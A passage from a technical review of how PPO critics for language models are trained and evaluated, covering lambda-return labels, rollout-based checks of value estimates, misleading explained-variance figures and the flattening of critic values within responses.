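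$$\hat V(s) = \sum_{s'} \frac{n(s')}{n(s)}\,\hat V(s') = \frac{1}{n(s)} \sum_{i \text{ through } s} R_i$$

The right-hand side is the Monte Carlo average. Repeating the step backward to the prompt gives the same result at every prefix, with or without per-token penalties.

Temporal-difference learning also loses its larger gain for estimating advantages. Cheikhi and Russo bound its error in estimating the difference in value between two states by the expected time until attempts from those states cross. Responses that choose different next tokens cross only when both have ended, so the bound depends on the full remaining length of the response.

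A lookup table would be a poor critic with either method. Long prefixes rarely recur, so it would mostly store the scores of single responses.

Cheikhi and Russo illustrate this limit with an online shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to one checkout page. If the checkout page is a single state, visitors to every version help estimate the chance of a sale there. That benefit vanishes if the state also includes the version a visitor saw. They describe how much of the past to remember as an open question, closely tied to approximating values instead of storing them in a table.

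### What a neural network can pool

Because a critic is a neural network, it can share evidence between prefixes that a table would treat separately. It turns each prefix into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the value from that. Training on one prefix therefore also changes the predicted values for prefixes with similar representations. If "Sure" and "Certainly" have similar representations, outcomes after "Sure" also affect the value predicted after "Certainly", and vice versa.

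A network trained only on final outcomes, without temporal-difference learning, also does this kind of pooling, because it applies what it learned from one response to similar prefixes in others. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) tested how much the choice of target matters when the network generalizes in this way. An agent had to carry boxes to target positions on a grid. In one setup, it moved two boxes during training while a third was already in place, then had to move all three in the test.

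Temporal-difference versions of the algorithms did slightly better, but most Monte Carlo versions also handled the new task well. The exception was the Monte Carlo version of the value-learning algorithm DQN, whose failure Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute mainly to poor exploration. Replacing a small network with a large one made more difference than changing the training target.

A harder setup favoured temporal-difference learning more clearly. During training the agent moved boxes only between adjacent quarters of the board, and in the test it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. DQN with temporal-difference targets was nearly perfect with one box, while two Monte Carlo algorithms did much worse. With four boxes, DQN's success rate also fell to zero. These experiments measured completed tasks rather than the accuracy of values, and positions on a small grid can recur,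 unlike the prefixes of a response. The results show that Monte Carlo critics can generalize but don't settle which target is better for text.

How much a critic should pool prefixes also depends on where the reward comes from. When an automatic check scores only the final answer to a mathematics problem, two prefixes that have reached the same correct equation probably have similar values, even if they reached it differently. A reward model trained on human preferences scores the whole response, so an insult in the first line can still lower the score of a response that continues for another 300 tokens. A critic that pools prefixes by their most recent sentences would often misjudge their values. Success with pooling in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that pooling would work with human preferences.

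Wrongly pooling states can cause errors in temporal-difference learning that more data won't fix. In the original example, suppose C is again one state for both openings, but attempts actually succeed 90% of the time after A and 40% of the time after B, and A opens a tenth of attempts. With unlimited data, both methods give C a value of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45, because both treat it as one state. Monte Carlo still learns the correct values of 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, but temporal-difference learning gives both openings 0.45.

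With only ten attempts, one of them from A, the better method depends on facts that a developer usually doesn't know:

| True chance of success | Monte Carlo's mean squared error at A | Temporal-difference learning's mean squared error at A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% after either opening | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 90% after A, 40% after B | 0.09 | 0.225 |

*Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) points out that when a network estimates values instead of a lookup table, both Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning can be biased even with unlimited data, because the network may be unable to represent the true values. In its example, a network overestimates the value of a state near a wall, and temporal-difference learning spreads this error to the state before it. Where values change smoothly, bootstrapping can still speed up learning.

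When similar states have very different true values, a network tends to blur the boundary between them. Each round of bootstrapping then spreads the error further into the surrounding states. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) calls this spread leakage propagation. The problem does not arise when the network represents the states on either side of the boundary very differently.

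Text fits the bad case because consecutive prefixes share all but one token, yet can have very different values. In the TPPO example, a false claim about an equation lowered the estimated chance of success by 0.992. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that critics trained on mathematics problems have similar representations for neighbouring prefixes. Training on neighbouring prefixes also changes the network's weights in similar directions, and this similarity falls as the distance between the prefixes grows. Pooling is therefore strong within a single response, but the gain in Cheikhi and Russo's theorem comes from pooling between different responses.

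General theory gives no firm reason to prefer temporal-difference learning here. Cheikhi and Russo note that when values are approximated, the main guarantee is that it converges to values with a larger mean squared error than Monte Carlo's, and that researchers have constructed cases where it diverges. It is supposed to make up for this by learning faster, and they cite experiments, intuition and folklore as support.

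### How the final score fades from the labels

Lowering $\lambda$ also changes how much of each label comes from the reward model. Writing out the sum of TD errors and collecting the terms for each prediction gives

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l r_{t+l} \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\, V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+k})$$

With no KL penalty, every reward is 0 except the last, and the first sum reduces to $\lambda^{T-t} R(x,y)$. The rest of the label consists of the critic's predictions, whose weights add up to $1 - \lambda^{T-t}$. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same weights for the advantage that the policy uses.

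For "Perhaps" in the cat-name answer, four tokens before the end, the final score has a weight of 0.95⁴ = 0.81. The four later predictions share the remaining 0.19, and the label comes to 0.934. In longer responses the final score's weight shrinks quickly:

| Tokens from here to the last one | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
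| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95 for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, where the final score still had a weight of at least 9% at the first token. With the same setting in a thousand-token response, the first token's target comes almost entirely from the critic's own predictions. *VAPO* (2025) uses the figure of 0.006 to argue that errors in those predictions dominate in long responses.

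The KL penalty further obscures human preferences in the label, because nearby penalties keep almost their full weight. If the penalty averages 0.002 per token, a prefix 100 tokens from the end has about 0.04 of penalties in its label at $\lambda = 0.95$, while a final score of 1 contributes 0.006. The directly observed part of the label then reflects distance from the original model more than what people preferred.

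### Whether early tokens still get a signal

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the same decay, that early tokens in a long response cannot receive the reward model's signal when $\lambda$ is below 1. This is true of the direct signal in a single set of labels, but over repeated updates the score can still reach early tokens through the critic's predictions.

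A lookup table shows how long that takes. Let a response score 1, let every prediction start at 0, and let the table adopt its new labels completely in each round. After the first round, the prediction $n$ tokens before the last one is $\lambda^n$. In the second round, labels also draw on later predictions that the first round has already raised. After $k$ rounds the prediction is

$$V_k(n) = \Pr\big[\operatorname{Binomial}(n,\,1-\lambda) \le k-1\big]$$

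We can see why by tracing a label forward through the remaining $n$ prefixes. At each prefix, the trace stops with probability $1-\lambda$ and uses the stored prediction. That prediction came from the previous round, in which the trace could also stop. The final score reaches the label within $k$ rounds unless the trace stops $k$ or more times.

At $\lambda = 0.95$, the prediction for a prefix 100 tokens back is 0.006 after one round, 0.12 after three, 0.62 after six and 0.97 after ten. For a prefix 1,000 tokens back, the prediction reaches 0.5 after about 50 rounds and 0.9 after about 60. Even at $\lambda = 0$, the score would reach that prefix after 1,001 rounds. The decay therefore delays the signal by roughly $(1-\lambda)n$ rounds but does not remove it.

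In PPO, a round is usually a new batch of responses, and training often runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds, so a delay of 60 would be tolerable if the table were a fair model of a critic. But a new batch rarely contains the same long prefixes, so the final score can affect predictions for earlier tokens only if the network applies what it learned near the end of old responses to the middle of new ones. The network's predictions also move only part of the way towards their labels in each batch, and the policy keeps changing. Yuan and colleagues' claim is too strong mathematically, but in practice the critic may well learn the values of early tokens very slowly.

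When $\lambda$ is below 1, the label for a prefix includes errors from the critic's later predictions. If all of those predictions are 0.2 too high, the label for a prefix 100 tokens before the last one is about 0.2 too high at $\lambda = 0.95$. At $\lambda = 1$, these errors don't affect the label.

When the critic's predictions are accurate, however, the decay helps. If the critic is exact, the label has the correct average at any $\lambda$, and lowering $\lambda$ only removes noise. In a 400-token response whose score has a variance of 1, spread evenly over the tokens, the label for the first prefix has a variance of 1 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.026 at $\lambda = 0.95$. But an exact critic needs no further training. During training, bootstrapping helps only when predictions for later prefixes are already more accurate than those for earlier ones.

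Yuan and colleagues doubt that critics in language-model training need this reduction in noise. PPO's usual settings come from simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, where rewards accumulate over an attempt and so does their variance. A language model normally gets one score per response, and the variance of that score doesn't have to grow with the response's length. Yuan and colleagues also expect training at $\lambda = 1$ to be more stable, because the labels don't depend on the critic. When $\lambda$ is below 1, an update that raises one prediction can also raise the predictions near it, and these can raise the next set of labels.

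### Final outcomes as the default label

The critic's labels and the policy's advantages can use different values of $\lambda$. Yuan and colleagues proposed 1 for the critic and 0.95 for the policy, and tested this on mathematics problems. *VAPO* also uses 1 for the critic, but sets the policy's value from the response length $\ell$, using $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha\ell)$. The final score then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token of any long response. Wei and colleagues give this weight as 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$. A low $\lambda$ for the policy can still let the critic's errors affect the policy, but setting the critic's $\lambda$ to 1 keeps those errors out of its own labels.

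Final outcomes are now a common training target for critics. Wei and colleagues used them for every critic in their comparison, so their results for different values of $\lambda$ concern the policy's advantages, not the critic's target. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) sets $\lambda$ to 1 for both and advises against low values in language-model training because of the bias they introduce.

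Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested the critic's target separately by keeping $\lambda$ at 0.99 for the policy and changing only the critic's labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached a reward close to 1. Training was unstable when the labels also used $\lambda = 0.99$. Using the final outcome as the label made training steadier, and the reward rose faster.

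Explained variance, a common measure of a critic's fit, is 1 minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of its labels, so 1 is a perfect fit. The unstable critic's explained variance rose quickly towards 1 when measured against the labels at $\lambda = 0.99$, because those labels contained the critic's own earlier predictions. In an extreme case, a critic could assign each prompt a random number and predict it at every token. At a prefix 500 tokens before the last one, that number would have over 99% of the weight in the label, so explained variance would be close to 1 even though the predictions were unrelated to the reward. Developers who train with $\lambda$ below 1 should therefore measure the fit against observed returns.

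Qi and colleagues' comparison used an automatic check of the final answer, and the results could differ for human preferences. Reward-model scores are graded, the KL penalty adds rewards along the way, and responses are often shorter, so a $\lambda$ slightly below 1 may do little harm. But the tree argument applies to both kinds of reward, and pooling prefixes wrongly is probably more harmful when the score depends on the whole text. The final outcome is the safer label for preferences too, unless a developer has evidence that the critic's later predictions are accurate.

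The final score is also a noisy target. Suppose two possible next tokens differ in value by 0.05 and final scores after each have a standard deviation of 1. A lookup table would need about 800 responses through each token to reduce the standard error of the estimated difference to 0.05, the size of the difference itself. Training provides far fewer responses for most prefixes, so a critic can learn such differences only by generalizing from other text.

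## Checking a critic against repeated continuations

A single final score is as noisy for testing a critic as it is for training one. Checking the critic's prediction for a prefix therefore requires sampling many completions of that prefix from the policy and comparing the prediction with their average reward.

Repeated continuations are awkward to run in most reinforcement learning environments, which can restart only from the beginning. A language model can restart from any point in a response because it continues whatever text it receives. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) used this property to test PPO's critics and to train models without them.

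### How the test works

1. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, and the tester cuts each response at positions chosen in advance.
2. The same policy writes $K$ new continuations from each prefix.
3. The tester scores every continuation with the training reward and averages the returns for each prefix.
4. The critic predicts a value for each prefix, and the tester compares it with the average.
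5. The tester repeats the comparison with a simple substitute for the critic, such as the average reward for the whole prompt.

The average from the third step is the rollout reference:

$$\hat V_K(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G^{(k)}$$

Each return $G^{(k)}$ includes any KL penalties from the prefix onward.

Continuations come from the same policy only if they use the same sampling settings as well as the same weights. *ExTra* (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty about its next tokens could identify promising prefixes. The experiment cut 32 responses to each of 22 mathematics problems at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their reasoning steps, then sampled 16 continuations from each prefix. The original responses used a temperature of 1.0, but the continuations used 0.7 and excluded the least probable tokens. Their success rates therefore measure a less random policy than the one that generated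 the prefixes. A critic trained at temperature 1.0 would appear inaccurate against these rates even if it predicted its own policy's success rates exactly.

The critic should also not have trained on the responses used in the check. Otherwise, it may have memorized a response's outcome of 0 or 1, while the true value halfway through could be 0.5. Li and colleagues use a rollout reference to tell whether a critic agrees with the prefix values or has only fitted single outcomes.

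### How many continuations are enough

If the final scores from a prefix have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the reference has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a true chance of success $p$, this becomes

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

| Continuations per prefix | True value 0.5 | True value 0.9 | Difference between two prefixes, both near 0.5 | Reward-model score with standard deviation 1 |
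|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.236 | 0.333 |
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.067 | 0.158 | 0.224 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.063 |

Even an exact critic would appear to make mistakes when checked against a finite number of continuations. At a true value of 0.5, it would differ from a reference estimated from 20 continuations by 0.09 on average, and from one estimated from 256 by 0.025. If predictions within 0.05 of the reference counted as correct, this critic would pass about half the time with 20 continuations and 88% of the time with 256.

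Small differences in value take many continuations to measure, because halving the standard error requires four times as many. If two prefixes have values near 0.5 that differ by 0.05, measuring the difference with a standard error half its size takes 800 continuations from each prefix. A difference of 0.01 takes 20,000 from each. If a 400-token response starts with an even chance of success and the uncertainty resolves evenly across tokens, the value typically changes by 0.025 per token. Measuring one such change with the same relative precision takes 3,200 continuations from each of the prefixes before and after the token.

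Researchers therefore usually compare whole steps or longer stretches. Wang and colleagues place checkpoints at fixed fractions of a response and compare the change in the critic's value between two checkpoints with the change in the reference value. They point out that a critic can match the reference over a stretch and still get the sign of the change wrong at some tokens within it.

Average error over many prefixes is much cheaper to estimate than the value of any one of them. The reference's noise is independent of the critic's prediction, so it adds a known amount to the squared error:

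$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(s) - \hat V_K(s))^2\big] = \big(V(s) - V^\pi(s)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2(s)}{K}$$

The tester can estimate $\sigma^2$ from the spread of the $K$ returns and subtract the last term. The average is then correct with only a few continuations per prefix, provided there are many prefixes. Most published tests report absolute error, which has no such simple correction.

### PPO's critics on mathematics problems

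Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder problems from high-school competitions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They put the KL penalty in the policy's loss instead of the reward, so the correct value of a prefix was its chance of leading to a correct final answer. They also tuned PPO's settings and found that $\lambda = 1$ worked best.

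For the test, they divided solutions into reasoning steps and sampled 256 continuations from each step. The results below are for the larger model on MATH.

Few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the reference at first, but the share rose to 65% during training. The critic often gave high values to prefixes that almost always failed, and low values to prefixes that almost always succeeded. Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained a policy with their own method, VinePPO, which replaces the critic's predictions with estimates from a few continuations of each step (nine by default). Throughout training, between 70% and 90% of those estimates were within 0.05 of the reference.

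Most of the prefixes in the test must have had values close to 0 or 1, because estimates from only nine continuations would not otherwise have come within 0.05 of the true value so often. Nine pass-or-fail outcomes can average 0.44 or 0.56 but nothing in between, so their average can never be that close to a true value of 0.5. The critic's 65% therefore depends largely on recognizing nearly hopeless and nearly finished solutions, and gives little information about its accuracy on prefixes with intermediate values.

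In a harder test, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from a shared prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest reference value. Random choice would succeed 20% of the time. The critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly, while the estimates from continuations identified the best step much more often.

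Part of the critic's poor result could come from the test. The same paper finds that most steps barely change the chance of success, and when five options are almost equally good, which one ranks best depends on noise in the reference. If all five always succeed, the reference and the VinePPO estimates both produce a five-way tie, and they would agree automatically if ties went to the first option. The critic's outputs would rarely tie, so it would agree only by chance. Excluding prefixes where no option clearly leads would make the comparison fairer.

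The critic's error also grew as solutions went on, while the error of the continuation-based estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, whereas later steps are more varied. This explanation fits a separate comparison in which PPO training diverged at a sampling temperature of 1.0, where the responses were most diverse. But the error would also grow for a critic that ignored the response. If the policy solves a problem half the time, a constant prediction of 0.5 has no error at the start and an error of 0.5 at the end.

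In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 256 continuations on newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They compared an ordinary PPO critic with one that could also read two other responses to the same problem, usually one correct and one incorrect, with their outcomes labelled. The extra responses make the correct value easier to estimate but don't change it, because the policy writes each response independently.

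The ordinary critic's error again generally rose along the response. At the last position tested, its mean squared error was about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the critic with extra responses. Noise in a 256-sample reference contributes at most 0.001 to either figure. Liang and colleagues also took prefixes at the same stage from different responses to one problem and used each critic to pick the best. On a scale where random choice scores 0% and perfect choice scores 100%, the ordinary critic scored about 15% at the last position and the critic with extra responses about 50%.

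They then correlated each critic's step-to-step changes in value with the changes in the reference. For the two kinds of step that made up about 90% of the solutions, the correlation was near zero for the ordinary critic and about 0.2 for the other. Sampling noise lowers these correlations because the true changes are often small. But it affected both critics equally, so the second critic's higher correlation shows that the changes in the reference contained something a critic could predict.

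### What training gains from better values

Kazemnejad and colleagues improved the training of both their models by replacing the critic with continuations. Their method, VinePPO, reached higher test accuracy than PPO on both sets of problems, with a larger gap on MATH. On MATH, the smaller model trained with VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time, although each update took almost five times as long. The larger model needed 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time. The smaller model's accuracy also rose as the number of continuations per step increased from one to three to nine.

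Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate values, because the two methods share all other settings. But the methods also use the values differently. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO sets each token's advantage to the final outcome minus the critic's prediction, while VinePPO sets each step's advantage to the change in estimated success between its beginning and end. Even with an exact critic, PPO's advantage for an early step would include random variation from everything written afterwards. The gain is evidence that better credit assignment helps, but it doesn't show how much of PPO's weaker performance came from errors in the critic.

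VinePPO's estimates are noisy. In one solution from Kazemnejad and colleagues, the model adds 2 to a fraction by writing 2 as 14/7. The estimated chance of success falls by 0.3 at that step and rises by 0.4 at the next, although both steps are routine. With nine continuations, changes of this size are within two standard errors of zero. This noise averages out over many updates, unlike a critic's systematic errors.

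### Why a high explained variance proves little

The critics in Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments had an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9, and the researchers take this as a sign that the critics were well trained. They calculated it using the 256-sample references, which avoids the problem of labels that contain the critic's own predictions.

But a critic can reach such figures by predicting only each prompt's level. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time. A critic that uses only the prompt predicts 0.05 or 0.95 at every token. Outcomes have a variance of 0.25 overall and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 within each problem, so

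$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{0.0475}{0.25} = 0.81$$

The same critic scores even higher against rollout references for most of the response. At the first token, the true value is the problem's success rate, which the critic predicts exactly. True values then spread towards 0 and 1, and explained variance falls to 0.81 only at the end. A critic can therefore have an explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9 and still choose between next steps at close to chance.

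The figure depends heavily on the mix of problems. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prompt-only critic's explained variance against outcomes is 0.33. The figure also depends on what the tester compares the critic with. Liang and colleagues report 0.446 and 0.564 for their ordinary critics against single outcomes. Noise in single outcomes keeps even an exact critic below 1, so these figures can't be compared with the 0.7 to 0.9 for the earlier critics.

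Ranking measures have the same problem when they compare responses to different prompts. The usual one, AUC, is the chance that a critic scores a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. In the example with 5% and 95%, the prompt-only critic has an AUC of 0.95 over all problems but only 0.5 within each problem, which is no better than chance.

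*Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which uses a trained critic in place of the reward, scored responses from ten stages of training. The last of nine critic checkpoints separated correct from incorrect responses with an AUC of 0.965 overall and 0.842 within problems, while calling the shorter answer correct would have given 0.583. Across the nine checkpoints, within-problem AUC and explained variance had a correlation of 0.91, so explained variance may be useful for following one critic through training. But both measures tend to improve during training, which alone would produce a high correlation. The AUC figures also come from complete responses, so they are weak evidence about values partway through a response.

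A more informative score compares the critic's squared error with that of the prompt's average reward, $\bar R(x)$:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_s \big(V(s) - \hat V_K(s)\big)^2}{\sum_s \big(\bar R(x) - \hat V_K(s)\big)^2}$$

After the tester subtracts the reference's noise from both sums, an exact critic scores 1 and the prompt-only critic scores about 0. Similarly, *ExTra* uses correlations within each problem as its main statistic because differences in difficulty distort the correlation over all problems. A critic could still score above 0 by estimating each response's value from its opening and never updating the estimate, so the tester also needs to compare changes within a response, as Liang and colleagues did.

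### A benchmark with a frozen policy

*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) directly compares critics with the prompt's average reward. Its State Value Estimation Benchmark uses a frozen policy, so a critic can't be wrong merely because the policy has changed since the critic's last update. In the main test of PPO, the policy and the critic started from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The test used about 1,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prefixes, with 20 continuations from each prefix as the reference. Chen and colleagues kept only problems that the policy solved between 10% and 80% of the time, which removes many of the easy cases with values of 0 or 1.

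On problems unseen in training, the critic's mean absolute error was 0.161 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.169 with $\lambda = 0.95$. Giving every prefix the average reward of 40 responses to its prompt produced an error of 0.164. The critic's advantage of 0.003 with $\lambda = 1$ is too small to matter in practice. However, the comparison somewhat favors the average, because it came from 40 attempts at the same problem, while the critic had to estimate the difficulty from the text.

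Training the critic on the benchmark's own problems removes this disadvantage, but it helped only a little. One table lists the resulting error as 0.152 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.158 with $\lambda = 0.95$. Another lists only 0.158, next to the $\lambda = 1$ error for new problems, so it may mix the two settings. Either way, the critic is only slightly better than the average. Its predictions also clustered tightly around the prompt's average reward, an example of the value flattening that Li and colleagues study.

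The 20-sample reference accounts for part of every error in the benchmark, up to about 0.09 for a prefix with a true value of 0.5. Chen and colleagues' results for a 3-billion-parameter policy make it possible to estimate how much. They include the error of an estimate from one or two new continuations:

| Mean absolute error | Mathematics with many numbers | General mathematics | Science | General questions | Programming |
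|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's average reward | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic trained on the same problems | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| One new continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Two new continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |

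A single pass-or-fail outcome differs from the reference by $2p(1-p)$ on average, so the 0.223 in the first column implies an average $p(1-p)$ of about 0.11. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives 0.075, the largest mean absolute error that reference noise could give an exact critic. The same calculation gives limits between 0.06 and 0.08 for the other columns. Reference noise alone therefore can't explain the critics' errors. In every column, the PPO critic closed at most about a sixth of the gap between the prompt's average and an exact critic.

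Chen and colleagues' own estimators, Numca and Hista, don't need a trained critic. Both start from the 40 responses to a prompt and pool prefixes from different responses.

Numca treats two prefixes as equivalent if they contain the same set of numbers. Suppose eight of the 40 responses have a prefix whose only numbers are 12 and 36, and six of those eight end with the right answer. Numca then gives every such prefix a value of 0.75, whatever its wording. This works well for calculations. On science questions, where numbers rarely mark progress, it does no better than using the prompt's average.

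Hista uses the policy's hidden states, its internal representations of each token, to find the prefixes from other responses that are closest to a given prefix. It then averages the final rewards of those responses, giving closer prefixes more weight. Hista had a lower error than the PPO critic in all five columns. This benchmark is better evidence than Chen and colleagues' proof that Hista is no more biased than the plain average, because the proof assumes that the weighting corrects the average in the right direction and doesn't overshoot by too much.

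Both methods succeeded, which indicates that the 40 responses contained usable information about intermediate values that PPO's critic had not learned. But Hista was only about as accurate as averaging two new continuations, so none of these methods comes close to being as accurate as a good rollout reference.

### The same test with a preference reward model

Kazemnejad and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues all used verifiable rewards. Searches of papers from 2025 onward found no study that compared a critic with repeated continuations scored by a preference reward model, though an older one may exist. *PS-PPO* (2026) proposes a training method for RLHF, but it uses mathematics problems to illustrate how success rates change along a response, with 32 continuations from each prefix.

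The closest case is *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs for mathematical olympiad problems. Another language model graded each proof from 0 to 7. This grade resembles a preference score more than a check of the final answer does, because it depends on a judgment of the entire text. But it measures correctness on a fixed scale and wasn't based on human preferences.

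Wen and colleagues' critic also differs from PPO's in that it is the policy model itself, prompted for a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. Where possible, the prompt includes a correct solution from an earlier attempt. They tested the critic on 256 prefixes with 16 continuations each, using only problems on which it had already passed an accuracy check. Its mean absolute error was still 0.211.

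The error fell to 0.065 when Wen and colleagues let each continuation run for up to 10,000 tokens, used the critic's prediction for unfinished proofs and the real grade for finished ones, and averaged the 16 values. The reference came from the same 16 continuations, so the estimate and the reference would be identical in any group where every proof had finished. This appears to have happened in 91 of the 256 groups, in which case the average error in the 165 groups that involved the critic would be about 0.10. In these 165 groups, the correlation between the critic-based advantages and those from the final grades was 0.388. The critic therefore retained some information about which continuation was better, even with a graded reward.

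Adapting the test to human preferences would require three changes. The reward model would score the continuations. The tester would compare values only within prompts, because scores for different prompts have no common zero point. The tester would also need more continuations when the scores vary more. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a reference value needs about 1,000 continuations to reach the standard error that 256 continuations give for a pass-or-fail reward with a pass rate of 0.5.

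The test would take little computation, at least for short responses, so computation does not explain why it is missing. For summaries as short as those of Stiennon and colleagues, generating 256 continuations from each of 500 prefixes would produce at most about six million tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues report speeds of up to 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. At that speed, generating the continuations would take about 20 minutes. The reward model would then have to score 128,000 summaries, which is little work compared with a full training run.

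## Why critics give nearly the same value throughout a response, and attempts to fix it

Chen and colleagues found that a critic's predictions clustered around the prompt's average reward. Li and colleagues studied the causes of the same tendency within single responses, which they call value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, with PPO on mathematics problems with a pass-or-fail reward. For 64 responses, they sampled 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 evenly spaced positions and compared the resulting reference values with the critic's predictions.

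Although exact values can be flat over long stretches, the reference values here often changed sharply from one position to the next. The critic's predictions barely changed, and sometimes they moved in the wrong direction. This happened at every stage of training, in both correct and incorrect responses.

Critics' estimates are not always this flat. *S3AC* (2026) plots the estimates of a pretrained critic for a 35-billion-parameter model over one response. The estimate rises when the response reaches the candidate values and again when it reaches the requested term, but a single example can't show how common this is.

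Li and colleagues also reproduced flattening in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The exact value of a square is the chance of reaching the goal from there. Critics trained with the same settings on larger grids gave smoother and less accurate values. The agent probably also visited each square less often in larger grids, so a shortage of data could explain the trend.

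During training on mathematics, the critic became better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, as measured by AUC, while the share of its variance that lay within responses fell. This share can fall even if the critic's values vary as much within responses as before. For example, if the variance within responses stays at 0.01 while the variance between responses grows from 0.01 to 0.04, the share drops from 50% to 20%. Either way, the critic improved mostly at judging whole responses. AUC for whole responses doesn't measure variation within them, so it would miss the problem.

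### The variance term in the critic's loss

Li and colleagues trace part of the flattening to the critic's loss. With $\lambda = 1$ and no KL penalty, every prefix of a response has the same label $R$. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ the average prediction over the $T$ positions. Each error then has two parts, $R - v_t = (R - \bar v) + (\bar v - v_t)$. Squaring this and averaging over the response gives

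$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R - v_t)^2 = (R - \bar v)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\bar v - v_t)^2$$

The cross term vanishes because the deviations from $\bar v$ add up to zero. The first term on the right is the error of the mean, and the second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so for a given mean, any variation among the predictions increases the loss. Li and colleagues call this an implicit variance penalty. The algebra is the same for a preference score as for a pass-or-fail reward.

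The split describes one response, but a critic has to fit many, and its prediction for a prefix cannot depend on what comes later. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time. Its first step is good or bad with equal probability, and it goes on to succeed 90% of the time after a good step and 10% of the time after a bad one. The critic predicts a value for the prompt and another after the first step:

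| Critic | Error of the mean | Variance term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at both positions | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Exact: 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Variation in the exact critic's predictions adds 0.04 to its squared error, but having an average prediction closer to the outcome reduces the error by 0.12. This agrees with the general result that the true prefix values minimize the expected squared error. The objective alone therefore doesn't explain flattening. The cause must be limited data, a network that cannot represent the values, or an optimizer that doesn't find them.

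Limited data can make a critic's values flat. Once a prefix is long enough to occur in only one collected response, the prediction that best fits the data is that response's own outcome. A critic that fitted its training data perfectly would therefore stay at 0 or 1 from that point on, however much the true values varied. But the critics that Chen and colleagues tested mostly stayed near the prompt's average reward, because they had failed to learn which features of a partial solution make success more likely, not because they had memorized outcomes.

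One remedy is to give the prefixes of a response different labels. *FOCUS* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, samples extra continuations from selected prefixes, uses them to refine the value estimates, and trains the critic on the results. This selective sampling changes the proportions in which later outcomes occur under the policy, so *FOCUS* passes refined values back one level at a time instead of averaging all the later outcomes. The method adds real information about intermediate values but requires extra sampling.

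### Neighbouring prefixes push the critic the same way

Li and colleagues also propose a cause in the optimizer. A critic's last layer computes a value by multiplying the representation $h_t$ of a prefix by a list of weights $w$, so $v_t = w \cdot h_t$. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$ is $2(v_t - R)\,h_t$. Neighbouring prefixes have similar representations and the same label $R$, and their errors usually have the same sign. Their gradients therefore point in almost the same direction, so a thousand positions provide much less information than a thousand independent examples.

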